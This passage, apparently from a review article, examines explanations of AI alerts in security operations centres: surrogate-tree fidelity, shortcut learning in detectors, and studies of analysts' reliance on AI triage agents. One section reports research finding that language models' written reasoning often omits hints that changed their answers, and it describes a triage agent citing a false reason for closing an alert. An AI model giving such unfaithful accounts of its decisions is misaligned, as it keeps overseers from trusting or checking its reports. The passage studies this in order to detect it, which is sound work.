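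Jacobs and colleagues then examined a detector trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used public dataset with 13 types of attack. One is Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. The detector had caught every Heartbleed attack in the original test data, which contained as few as three examples. The tree showed that it recognised them by the size of the server's largest response. When the researchers removed that feature, one based on the time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. Both features had unusual values because the attack connections in the dataset had stayed open throughout. The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each response, and the detector missed all of them.

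Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models for network tasks and found signs of such problems in every one, although they called three of the problems only likely or potential.

Explanations can also guide a repair. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) gives an example from the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Trees extracted from four models had identical top branches, which relied on a packet's time to live, a counter that falls by one at each router. Almost all the machines that produced harmless traffic had the same value because of the network's flat layout. LIME and SHAP also pointed to this feature, but the researchers judged those results insufficient to prove that the models had learned a shortcut. They changed how they collected the data, and the new trees revealed a second shortcut. After they collected data again, the trees no longer showed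 an obvious shortcut.

The more recent *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) suggests that malware detectors have the same weakness. It studies packing, which compresses or encrypts a program. Malware authors use packing to hide their code, but legitimate developers use it to protect theirs, so a detector may learn to recognise packing instead of malicious behaviour. Mohammed and Zhang trained detectors on six mixtures of packed and unpacked files, with 8,792 files in each. They used TRUSTEE to find the most important features and inspected the files byte by byte.

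The text string "QQSV" was the top feature in most runs when all the harmless files were unpacked and all the malware was packed. The string is a trace of ordinary compiled code that packing hides. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. As packed files replaced the unpacked harmless ones, the detectors switched to fragments of digital certificates, which were more common in harmless software, and they still relied on these fragments when every file was packed. Mohammed and Zhang classed 85–90% of the important features across the experiments as artefacts unrelated to malicious behaviour.

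That percentage depends partly on judgement, because a valid certificate is real evidence about where a program came from. A byte fragment is much weaker evidence, since the detector does not check whether the certificate is valid. The study also gives no fidelity figures for its trees. In its tests on a second dataset, a single feature dominated almost every tree, but it was a different feature each time. Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the detector relied on one feature at a time, but without fidelity figures, readers cannot rule out that the trees described it badly.

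Explanations can expose a detector's faults, but they can also give developers some reason to think that it has learned about attacks. Warnecke and colleagues found irrelevant features in all four of their systems, such as the number of US letter-sized boxes in a PDF. They also found that one Android detector gave weight to permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges on premium numbers. For another Android detector, the explanations for one malware family highlighted code that intercepted texts and calls.

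Developers can work with an imperfect explanation because they can test it, for example by generating new attacks or collecting new traffic. An explanation that is right about one important feature may be enough to reveal a fault in the model. An analyst with a queue of alerts has no time for such tests and needs the explanation to be right about the alert on the screen.

### When the surrogate does not match the model

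The VPN case also shows that a tree with perfect fidelity can still misdescribe how the network decides. Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes the tree relied on, so that the VPN samples resembled ordinary traffic in those bytes. If the neural network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified all of these samples. But its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398, little better than random guessing, only after the researchers altered the first 128 bytes.

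The tree therefore passed the fidelity test but failed the deletion test. It correctly showed that the network relied on the format of the recording, but gave an incorrect account of how, because it captured only one of the network's several shortcuts. A developer who corrected those three bytes would not have repaired the model.

With other detectors, surrogate trees don't even reach high fidelity. *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024, revised 2025) applies TRUSTEE and SHAP to the detectors Kitsune, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD, using CIC-IDS-2017 and a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. On the paper's fidelity scale, 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the tree does no better than guessing the detector's average output every time.

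Only Kitsune's short trees had reasonable fidelity on both datasets, scoring 0.72 on Mirai and 0.92 on CIC-IDS-2017. The short trees for HorusEye and HELAD scored zero or slightly below on both. ENIDrift's scored about zero on Mirai and 0.53 on CIC-IDS-2017. A fuller tree for ENIDrift reached 0.72 on Mirai with only five nodes, but its features were numbered components of a vector, such as "f44", which an analyst could not interpret.

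Even Kitsune's result is uncertain. The full tree for Mirai had 133,377 nodes and a fidelity of 0.79, whereas Jacobs and colleagues had reported 0.99 for the same detector, tool and dataset. The tree still pointed to a real weakness. It relied mainly on the number and size of packets, and Kitsune's anomaly scores fell to normal levels when Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack traffic over more time.

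Kumar and Thing also measured what share of the features in TRUSTEE's trees appeared among SHAP's top features. On three subsets of Kitsune's data, the share was 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. (They report an average of 0.167, but the mean of these figures is 0.37.) HorusEye had the highest reported average, 0.381, even though its full tree matched the detector worse than a constant guess would have. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either describes the model correctly.

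### The case for models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, partly because she thinks better explanation methods cannot fix these problems. In her 2018 paper, she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, an organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader does not know when.

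Rudin also argues that simple, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features. Many different models usually fit the same dataset almost equally well, so she reasons that at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. By this argument, developers who choose an opaque model should have to show that a readable one would be less accurate.

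The same point applies to the 5G detector and its 16-rule surrogate. If the rules match the detector closely enough, the operator could run them in its place, and the explanation would then be exact. If the few mismatches include important attacks, the operator has reason to keep the original detector and to distrust the rules as an account of it.

Jacobs and colleagues reject Rudin's approach for network security, arguing that the patterns in network data are generally too complex for readable models to replace opaque ones. But results on standard datasets seem to favour Rudin. On CTU-13, Nadeem and colleagues compared a nine-node decision tree with a gradient boosting machine, an opaque model that combines many trees. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives harmful and harmless traffic equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. The decision tree scored 83.6% and the opaque model 86.4%.

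But both models had learned quirks of the dataset. They relied on a connection's start time and its source port, a number that the operating system usually assigns arbitrarily. The infected machines in CTU-13 used only a small set of these numbers. Moving the start time of one harmless connection back by four weeks changed the opaque model's classification from malicious (65% probability) to harmless (94% probability).

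Nadeem and colleagues removed both features and retrained the models. The opaque model fell to 74.4% and the decision tree to 58.1%, not far above guessing, which widened the gap between them from about 3 percentage points to 16. Nadeem and colleagues recommend interpretable models and expect them to lose less accuracy in security than elsewhere, partly because quirks are so common in the data. But their own experiment suggests that quirks can hide how much less accurate a simple model is.

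One small tree on one dataset also cannot refute Rudin's argument for carefully built readable models, since a larger tree or better features might have closed the gap. The opaque model may also have kept some of its lead by relying on other quirks in the data. In CTU-13, for example, most connections to the port used for remote desktop access come from harmless machines, and the opaque model classified one malicious connection to that port as harmless. A fair comparison would need readable models of several sizes and test traffic from a network that none of the models was trained on.

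Anyone who read the decision tree's nine nodes could see that it used the start time and the source port, without relying on a second method to describe it correctly. Interpretable models can learn the same quirks as opaque ones, but their quirks are easier to find.

### Reasons written by language models

Rudin's remedy is not available for a triage agent built on a large language model, because nobody can read the model's rules. The agent usually gives a written rationale instead, but this is another output of the same model and is not guaranteed to describe what led to the verdict.

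Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is accurate by adding or removing one piece of information, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention that information. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

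Both models date from early 2025 and the questions had nothing to do with security, so these rates cannot be applied to a current triage agent. The omission is a serious problem for a SOC. Suppose an agent closes the finance alert mainly because another product has labelled it "low severity", but writes that the employee often works late. The analyst may confirm that the employee works late and approve the verdict without questioning the label.

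An operator can look for such omissions by running the agent on old alerts with and without the severity label. If the verdict changes but the rationales never mention the label, they omit something that affected the verdict. Each version needs several runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The test can reveal only the influences that the operator varies, and a good result on old alerts does not guarantee that the next rationale will be faithful. Attackers can also manipulate explanations, including by writing text that the model reads.

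## Whether analysts want explanations and use them at work

SOC staff say in surveys and interviews that they want explanations of AI alerts, but when researchers logged one team's work, its analysts seldom opened the explanations. Analysts make more use of AI that explains the evidence, for example by telling them what a suspicious command does.

### What analysts say they want

Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, asked security professionals how they handle AI alerts and showed them two mock dashboards with explanations. Respondents were very interested in confidence scores, links between an alert and known attackers, and charts of each feature's contribution. But most had not yet adopted tools that explain their alerts, so they were rating something they had never used at work, and many had little or no experience with SHAP or LIME.

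The same group's *Too Much to Trust?* adds 24 interviews with SOC staff, in which the charts fared worse. Interviewees wanted to know which known sign of an attack had matched (such as an email from a blacklisted domain), how the alert compared with normal activity in their organisation, and what to do next. They rarely mentioned using feature charts during live work. One called the graphics merely "OK", and another said that long explanations of the algorithm slowed them down.

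The survey figures need more caution than the interviews. In the earlier paper, Rastogi and colleagues report that some of the 236 responses were AI-generated, though people had submitted them as their own. Three graduate researchers kept only the responses they judged to be human, but the paper does not give the number that remained. *Too Much to Trust?* reports 248 responses to what appears to be the same survey, and its methods section describes no such screening.

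Some interviewees would accept a less accurate system if it explained its outputs. One reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were. Analysts can learn this only if they find out afterwards when the information was wrong, and an analyst who closes a real attack as harmless may never find out.

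Rastogi and colleagues also drew a curve on which trust rises as an explanation gains detail, then falls once there is too much. They coded interview remarks by level of trust and amount of detail, then plotted the average trust score, from 1 to 5, for each amount of detail. For example, they coded an analyst's remark, "I'd trust the system if it summarizes the threat quickly", as high trust at moderate detail and low trust at extreme detail. They did not measure whether anyone relied on a system. The curve summarises opinions, and a designer cannot use it to work out how long an explanation should be.

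The paper also reports that a display the group designed cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a simulated SOC. This is weak evidence because the paper does not state how many analysts took part or who used which display.

In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC and had them compare two alerts about a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine to find out which services it runs. One alert came from a signature that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it with no explanation, with LIME's top three features, and with SHAP's top three.

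Participants found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand, though rigid. As a group, they did not expect either kind of alert to save them time, and they thought the neural network's alert required more knowledge and skill. One participant did see a time saving, because SHAP and LIME pointed to features that the participant would never have thought to check.

However, an unfamiliar feature may be either a discovery or a quirk of the training data. One of the three features in the SHAP table was a packet's time to live, a counter that the models on the California campus had used as a shortcut. The interviews did not test whether it was also a shortcut in this case.

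Eriksson and Grov had planned to hide the details of the model from analysts and were surprised that many participants wanted to know more about it than SHAP and LIME could show. This seems to contradict the interviews in *Too Much to Trust?*, where analysts cared little about the model's workings. Part of the difference may be in what Eriksson and Grov's participants wanted to know about the model. When they described a good alert, they asked how accurate the detector had been and who had built it. An analyst can learn these facts once and use them to judge every alert from that detector. Participants also had more time for such questions in an interview than they would with a queue of alerts waiting.

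### The Sandia deployment

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues recorded what analysts did instead of asking what they wanted. They worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and followed a team of 11 analysts who took turns handling incidents. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside office documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. Analysts then decided whether to promote an alert to an "event", which meant investigating it further.

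The analysts could already open an explanation of the classifier's output. The researchers added a tool that used a version of SHAP for decision trees. It showed the ten most influential features of a file, with red bars for signs of malware and green bars for signs that the file was harmless. Software recorded when an analyst clicked on the tool or moved the cursor over it, so analysts could take part without interrupting their work.

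Over the whole study, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them.

| | Before the new tool | After the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 36 days | 43 days |
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened an explanation | 2 (22%) | 2 (25%) |
| Average time those events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The new tool made almost no difference to how often analysts opened explanations. The jump in average time means little because it comes from one event that stayed open for about 23 hours, while the other closed after 52 minutes.

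Nyre-Yu and colleagues found no visible change in decisions either, but they had little chance of finding one. They concluded that the tool did not improve accuracy, but their tables show how often analysts agreed with the classifier, not how often they were right. Analysts had agreed with the classifier in all nine events before the tool arrived, so agreement could not have risen. Afterwards they disagreed in only one event, for which nobody had opened the explanation.

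The published tables also cover only the 17 events, so they do not show how often analysts opened an explanation for the other 2,817 alerts, where a quick reason to dismiss a file might have been most useful. The study is good evidence that a well-meant tool can go largely unused, but much weaker evidence about what happens when analysts read explanations.

### Why the analysts skipped the explanations

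The explanation was easy to overlook because the new tool sat in a fold-out menu in a separate file-scanning program, while the classifier's verdict appeared in the main system for tracking incidents. The researchers held one day of training, and some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the training. That cannot fully explain the low use, because analysts had opened the old explanations just as rarely.

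Analysts also had better evidence from other sources. Other software dealt with obvious malware automatically, so analysts saw only the hard cases, on which several detection methods often disagreed. Working out why one method had classified a file as it did could take longer than examining the file itself. The classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 promoted files benign, so the analysts presumably had other reasons to investigate them.

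Alternatively, the analysts may already have trusted the classifier and seen no need to question it. Nyre-Yu and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a 16-item questionnaire, but only one of the 11 analysts completed it. The researchers instead inferred trust from the analysts' behaviour and from an earlier study in which people who were not security analysts mostly agreed with an AI model whatever explanation they saw.

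Why analysts seldom use explanations matters more for accountability than the low use itself. An analyst who skips an explanation because she is examining the file is still checking the classifier, but one who skips it because she trusts the classifier may not be checking anything, and the logs could look the same in both cases.

### The people who maintain the model

After the disappointing deployment, Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three people who maintained the classifier or supported that work. They look for files the classifier has mislabelled, determine whether each is malicious, and decide whether to add it to the training data. Explanations were more useful to them than to the analysts, because the reasons for a wrong label can suggest which features the model lacks.

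They also found faults in the chart. All three wanted a measure of the classifier's confidence, which the chart lacked. It showed ten features out of hundreds without giving the totals for and against, so a reader could not tell how close the verdict had been. Some features had names that an analyst could not be expected to understand, such as "pdf text keyword view". The chart also did not show which part of the file had triggered a feature, so anyone who wanted to check had to open the file in another program.

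Some of these faults would put off analysts too, so more of those in the SOC might have read a better chart, although they could still have chosen to examine the file itself. The evidence of the maintainers' interest is also limited to interviews with three people in one organisation, and the researchers did not log whether those three went on to use the tool.

The interviews showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' judgement more than the classifier's, while the analysts tended to agree with the classifier. If analysts agree without checking and the maintainer takes their decisions as correct, the classifier's mistakes could enter its training data as confirmed verdicts. Maintainers can prevent this by repeating the investigation, but they only sometimes do.

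### Explanations of the evidence

Analysts behave differently when they can ask for the explanation they need. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The largest group, 31%, were about computer commands, and analysts typically pasted in a command and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% were about scripts and other code.

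GPT-4 explained the evidence in these exchanges, whereas the Sandia chart explained a classifier's verdict. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar command on the finance employee's laptop needs to know whether it copies files or checks for updates. The answer helps her judge the case no matter which detector raised the alert.

Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the queries. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from the Australian science agency that analysed the data, presents this as a preference for evidence and context over direct answers. That may be right, but the low share could also reflect how eSentire set up the system. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to the company's security systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It would often have had little basis for a verdict,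 so analysts had little reason to ask for one.

Use was also uneven. Singh and colleagues classed 34 of the 45 analysts as low users, while one analyst sent about 600 queries. The ranking of the main tasks stayed the same even when the researchers left out the heaviest users. Daily use grew from fewer than 10 queries in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. Thirteen analysts stopped within two months. Most showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after GPT-4 refused a request.

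The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or whether analysts made better or faster decisions with them. Ndichu and colleagues describe it as preliminary evidence from a single organisation. GPT-4 is also now an old model, and newer agents can look up evidence in a SOC's own systems.

The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied had such an agent. Experienced analysts could choose whether to use it during the last four months of fieldwork. The researchers concluded that analysts mainly needed output that was easy to verify, and that accurate results alone were not enough. They made the agent present its evidence in the same form as an analyst's own report. After feedback, they also had it attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, so that analysts could see the result without repeating the search.

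Analysts could also change the agent's instructions. Some wanted it to look up every outside address before searching the internal logs, while others wanted it to identify the machine first and stop if the traffic had an innocent explanation. They kept several versions of the instructions and switched between them. An analyst who has set the order of the steps knows part of why the agent acted as it did, which a chart of feature weights could not show her.

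Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its most frequent users 30–50% of their time on each case. The saving is uncertain because they compared recorded times with analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Use was voluntary, so the most frequent users may also have been those the agent suited best. The study had no control group, and it cannot separate the effect of the screenshots from that of the other changes or of growing familiarity.

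*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in a company's SOC. Two doctoral students spent six months with the security team and built language-model tools with its members, including one that helped write database queries and one that traced the cause of an incident. The staff were sceptical at first but kept using the tools after repeated testing and revision. Some researchers worked on both studies, and they helped build the tools whose adoption they were judging. The studies' success may also be hard to repeat in a SOC that buys a finished product and has no researchers to change it.

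### The worry about over-reliance

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Many said a lack of explanations was a serious obstacle and wanted reasons and sources so they could check a language model's assessment. Others doubted that this would help. One analyst warned that the sources a model cites are not always reliable, and an engineer pointed out that a model can produce persuasive arguments when it is wrong.

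The researchers asked participants to rate five risks of language models: hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants feared that an analyst who trusted a wrong answer would let a real attack through, and a few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that when a tool works well, people could skip a review because it is easier, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to that.

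Over-reliance and hallucination are closely connected, because a false statement does the most harm when nobody checks it. The ranking suggests that practitioners expect models to make mistakes and worry more that their colleagues will miss them. The willingness to accept a less accurate system that explains its outputs therefore looks less reassuring.

The researchers chose the five risks that participants ranked, and a different list could have put a different risk first. Many participants also raised attacks on the models, which were not on the list. Only seven of the 25 participants were analysts, and the rest were engineers, managers, security chiefs and people who test defences by attacking them. The researchers recorded what participants believe about over-reliance but did not observe how often it happens.

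Practitioners raise some of the same worries without being given a list of them. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what practitioners write about language models on Reddit. According to Banstola and colleagues, research on such discussions and a separate set of 28 interviews found substantial use, along with concerns about reliability, verification and data leaks.

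One manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed gave an example of an explanation that would be correct but useless. A language model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. A list of those features would have described the model's reasoning well enough, but the analyst needed the backup schedule, which the model did not have.

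### Which explanation suits which role

These studies suggest that different roles need different explanations, though the evidence for some roles is thin.

| Role | Useful explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 analyst | A short reason, the matching sign of an attack and a next step | Rastogi and colleagues, 9 interviews |
| Tier 2 analyst | A timeline that links related alerts, with evidence from several systems | Rastogi and colleagues, 11 interviews |
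| Tier 3 analyst | The model's workings and how uncertain it is | Rastogi and colleagues, 4 interviews |
| Model maintainer | Feature attributions, confidence and the causes of wrong verdicts | Nyre-Yu and colleagues, 3 interviews |

For the finance login, a tier 1 analyst could act on "new phone registered eight minutes before the login; call the employee". A tier 2 analyst would want to know whether the same phone or address had appeared in other accounts. The SHAP values of 0.45 for the address and 0.40 for the transfer would be most useful to the maintainer, who might wonder why the detector gave no weight to the phone. If an operator gives everyone the SHAP chart, most analysts will therefore probably ignore it.

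Analysts' need for explanations depends on their experience as well as their role. Senior analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they had little need for step-by-step guidance, but thought it could help new staff as a more experienced colleague would. However, some practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors. If they are right, new analysts would gain the most from written explanations but would also be the least able to spot errors in them.

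## Whether explanations improve decisions or only raise confidence

Suppose a triage model classifies 1,000 alerts, 900 of them correctly, and analysts review every verdict. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the correct verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. These invented figures illustrate how explanations can make analysts' decisions more accurate overall while weakening their oversight of the model's errors.

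| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 900) | 720 | 855 | 900 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (of 100) | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 770 | 875 | 900 |

Correct decisions rise from 770 to 875, which a vendor could fairly call an improvement, but the analysts catch only 20 of the model's errors instead of 50. They would make more correct decisions if they approved every verdict without reading it, because this model is right more often than they are.

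The objection that explanations give false assurance rests on the possibility that a manager could see accuracy figures improve while more of the system's mistakes went uncaught.

Appropriate reliance is therefore a stricter standard than accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines it as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. People who score well only because they go along with an accurate system do not meet this standard. In the invented example, the gap between how often analysts accept right and wrong verdicts shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15.

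Whether the explanations are still worth having depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If all 1,000 verdicts were "harmless", rejecting a right one would waste an investigation and accepting a wrong one would mean missing an attack. The explanations would then prevent 135 wasted investigations but lead to 30 more missed attacks. They would do more harm than good if a missed attack were more than 4.5 times as harmful as a wasted investigation.

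### Analysts and a phishing agent

The best evidence from security professionals comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own agent on 167 security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a short written rationale for each. (A third group received the emails in the agent's order of priority, but without its verdicts or any mention of AI.)

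The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted one false positive and one false negative in each queue. To make a false negative, he took a phishing email, changed the agent's verdict to harmless and attached a rationale that suited a legitimate email of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the rationale for a real Microsoft 365 message.

The table shows how often the analysts' decisions matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its matches are coincidental.

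| Agent's verdict | Control group | Group with verdicts and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, but wrong | 17% | 46% |
| Malicious, and right | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 48% | 54% |

The results for emails that the agent labelled harmless resemble the invented example. In each queue, the agent labelled 20 emails harmless and was wrong about one, a planted attack. On average, analysts with the agent classified about 17 of these 20 emails correctly, compared with 13 in the control group. But they caught the planted attack only 54% of the time, compared with 83% in the control group. By these averages, the agent prevented about four false alarms per queue and added 0.29 missed attacks, so it did more good than harm unless a missed attack was over 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

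The analysts had some reason to agree, because Bono had told them that about 95% of the agent's harmless verdicts were correct, which was also the true rate in their queues. For the malicious verdicts, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept those verdicts without checking them, and notes that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

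No group in the trial saw the verdicts without the rationales, so the trial cannot show how much of the over-reliance came from the rationales. The verdict appeared on the main screen and the rationale in a separate text file, which some analysts may never have opened, just as the analysts at Sandia seldom opened theirs. Bono also made sure that no detail in a planted rationale obviously conflicted with the email. When a real agent makes a mistake, its rationale may contain such a conflict, which an analyst might notice.

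Bono recommends that the agent close the emails it considers harmless without human review, as the product already does, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. This saves a lot of time, but the analysts would have caught none of the planted attacks under this arrangement, whereas they caught about half of them in the trial.

### Experiments that vary the explanation

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who see a verdict with people who see the same verdict explained. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) made this comparison with 159 participants, most of them students, who judged whether a model's positive predictions, called alerts in the study, were correct. The predictions were about income and school grades, so the results apply to security only by analogy.

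In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw each case with the model's confidence score and then again with a SHAP chart added. Accuracy was 59% without the chart and 61% with it. A further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points, so a small sample probably does not explain the lack of an effect. The second experiment, which had 57 participants and used predictions about mathematics grades, also found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort.

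The charts did change what people thought about. In one case from the second experiment, 11 of 29 participants who saw a SHAP chart mentioned the pupil's absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 who did not see one. Considering a new feature evidently did not improve their judgements. In the first experiment, participants mentioned the confidence score more often than any other evidence except the facts of the case. Weerts and colleagues find this worrying because such scores are often badly calibrated.

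*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports more encouraging figures. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each classify 16 simulated alerts like those in a SOC. Every alert came with an AI recommendation, and the recommendations were explained in four styles in turn. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar, and participants could open a written rationale beneath it.

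| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 77.9 |

The style of explanation seems to matter, but the study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the four styles was better than a bare recommendation. Rajhans calls the last measure "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system. Calibrated trust would be high when the system was right and low when it was wrong, which a single average score cannot show.

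The study also measures how often participants changed their decision after reading an explanation. The rate ranged from 12% with the confidence display to 23% with the hybrid. Rajhans describes the changes under the hybrid style as justified, but the measure includes every change, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a better measure of automation bias, which counts the cases in which a wrong recommendation leads someone to abandon a correct first judgement.

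Written rationales were the fastest style to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Even so, Rajhans recommends them as the main form of explanation for junior analysts, with counterfactuals available if they want more. But the study's results suggest that junior analysts should see the counterfactual first, at least when they have time.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) selects the features of an alert that seem most relevant and presents evidence for and against each type of attack, but leaves the user to decide which type it is, without a recommendation. In a test with 13 non-experts, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% when the AI selected the evidence, but fell back to 65.4% when participants could switch features on and off themselves. Participants also had explanations in the baseline condition, so the gain seems to have come from having less to look at. Thirteen people are too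 few to confirm this, and a system that selects the evidence can also leave out something important.

People can also question a language model about an alert, which may help them more than a fixed explanation. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 non-experts judged emails and 24 judged network traffic. They worked first alone and then with a language model, except for some of the email group, who did the reverse. The table gives their F1 scores.

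| Task | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On both tasks, people working with the model did better than people or the model alone, which would be impossible if they had simply copied its answers. Across both tasks, participants changed a wrong answer to match a correct model in 28 cases. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 14 cases, more than the eight in which they gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one.

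However, each person judged only two or three cases in each condition. Everyone in the intrusion group worked alone first, so practice may explain part of that group's improvement. In the phishing task, participants were much more likely to follow the model's advice when it was worded definitively, which sometimes led them to accept its mistakes.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report a similar effect of assertive wording in a simulated SOC, even among participants who had earlier been sceptical. They also found that people who saw misleading recommendations early on kept checking and overriding the system after it had improved. They do not say how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable these patterns are.

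### Over-reliance outside security

Researchers have studied the problem in more depth with other tasks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether AI code auditors over-trust their own tools. It also summarises the research on people and separates two kinds of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by disabling the account of an employee who was only travelling. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. Explanations of alerts cannot prevent errors of omission, because there is no explanation for an attack that raises no alert.

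An influential experiment by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice, whether or not it was correct. Around 2020, many researchers had expected explanations to stop people from following wrong advice by exposing the faulty reasoning behind it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) review this work in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and cite a later meta-analysis, which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations added no further improvement on average.

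In Mishra and colleagues' own experiment, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants made more correct decisions with explanations because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right, but they became no better at noticing its mistakes.

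Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Yet by design, the system was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. In a SOC, agreement between two detectors is often real evidence that they are right, particularly if they use different data. But two detectors trained on the same flawed dataset can agree because of that flaw, and an analyst may take their agreement as confirmation.

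Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations did not help people find errors because they described how the system reached its answer but added no evidence about the car. They cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who could see a model's workings were less likely to notice its large errors. An explanation can therefore describe the model accurately and still draw attention away from the alert.

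Persuasive explanations may be worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model's explanations made people rely more on its predictions. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not change.

Under-reliance is sometimes the larger problem, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If analysts distrust a good detector, anything that makes them accept its advice more often will prevent some errors. But SOC staff told Rastogi and colleagues that they would accept a less accurate system if it provided explanations, which puts them at risk of accepting incorrect advice.

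### Evidence that is cheap to check

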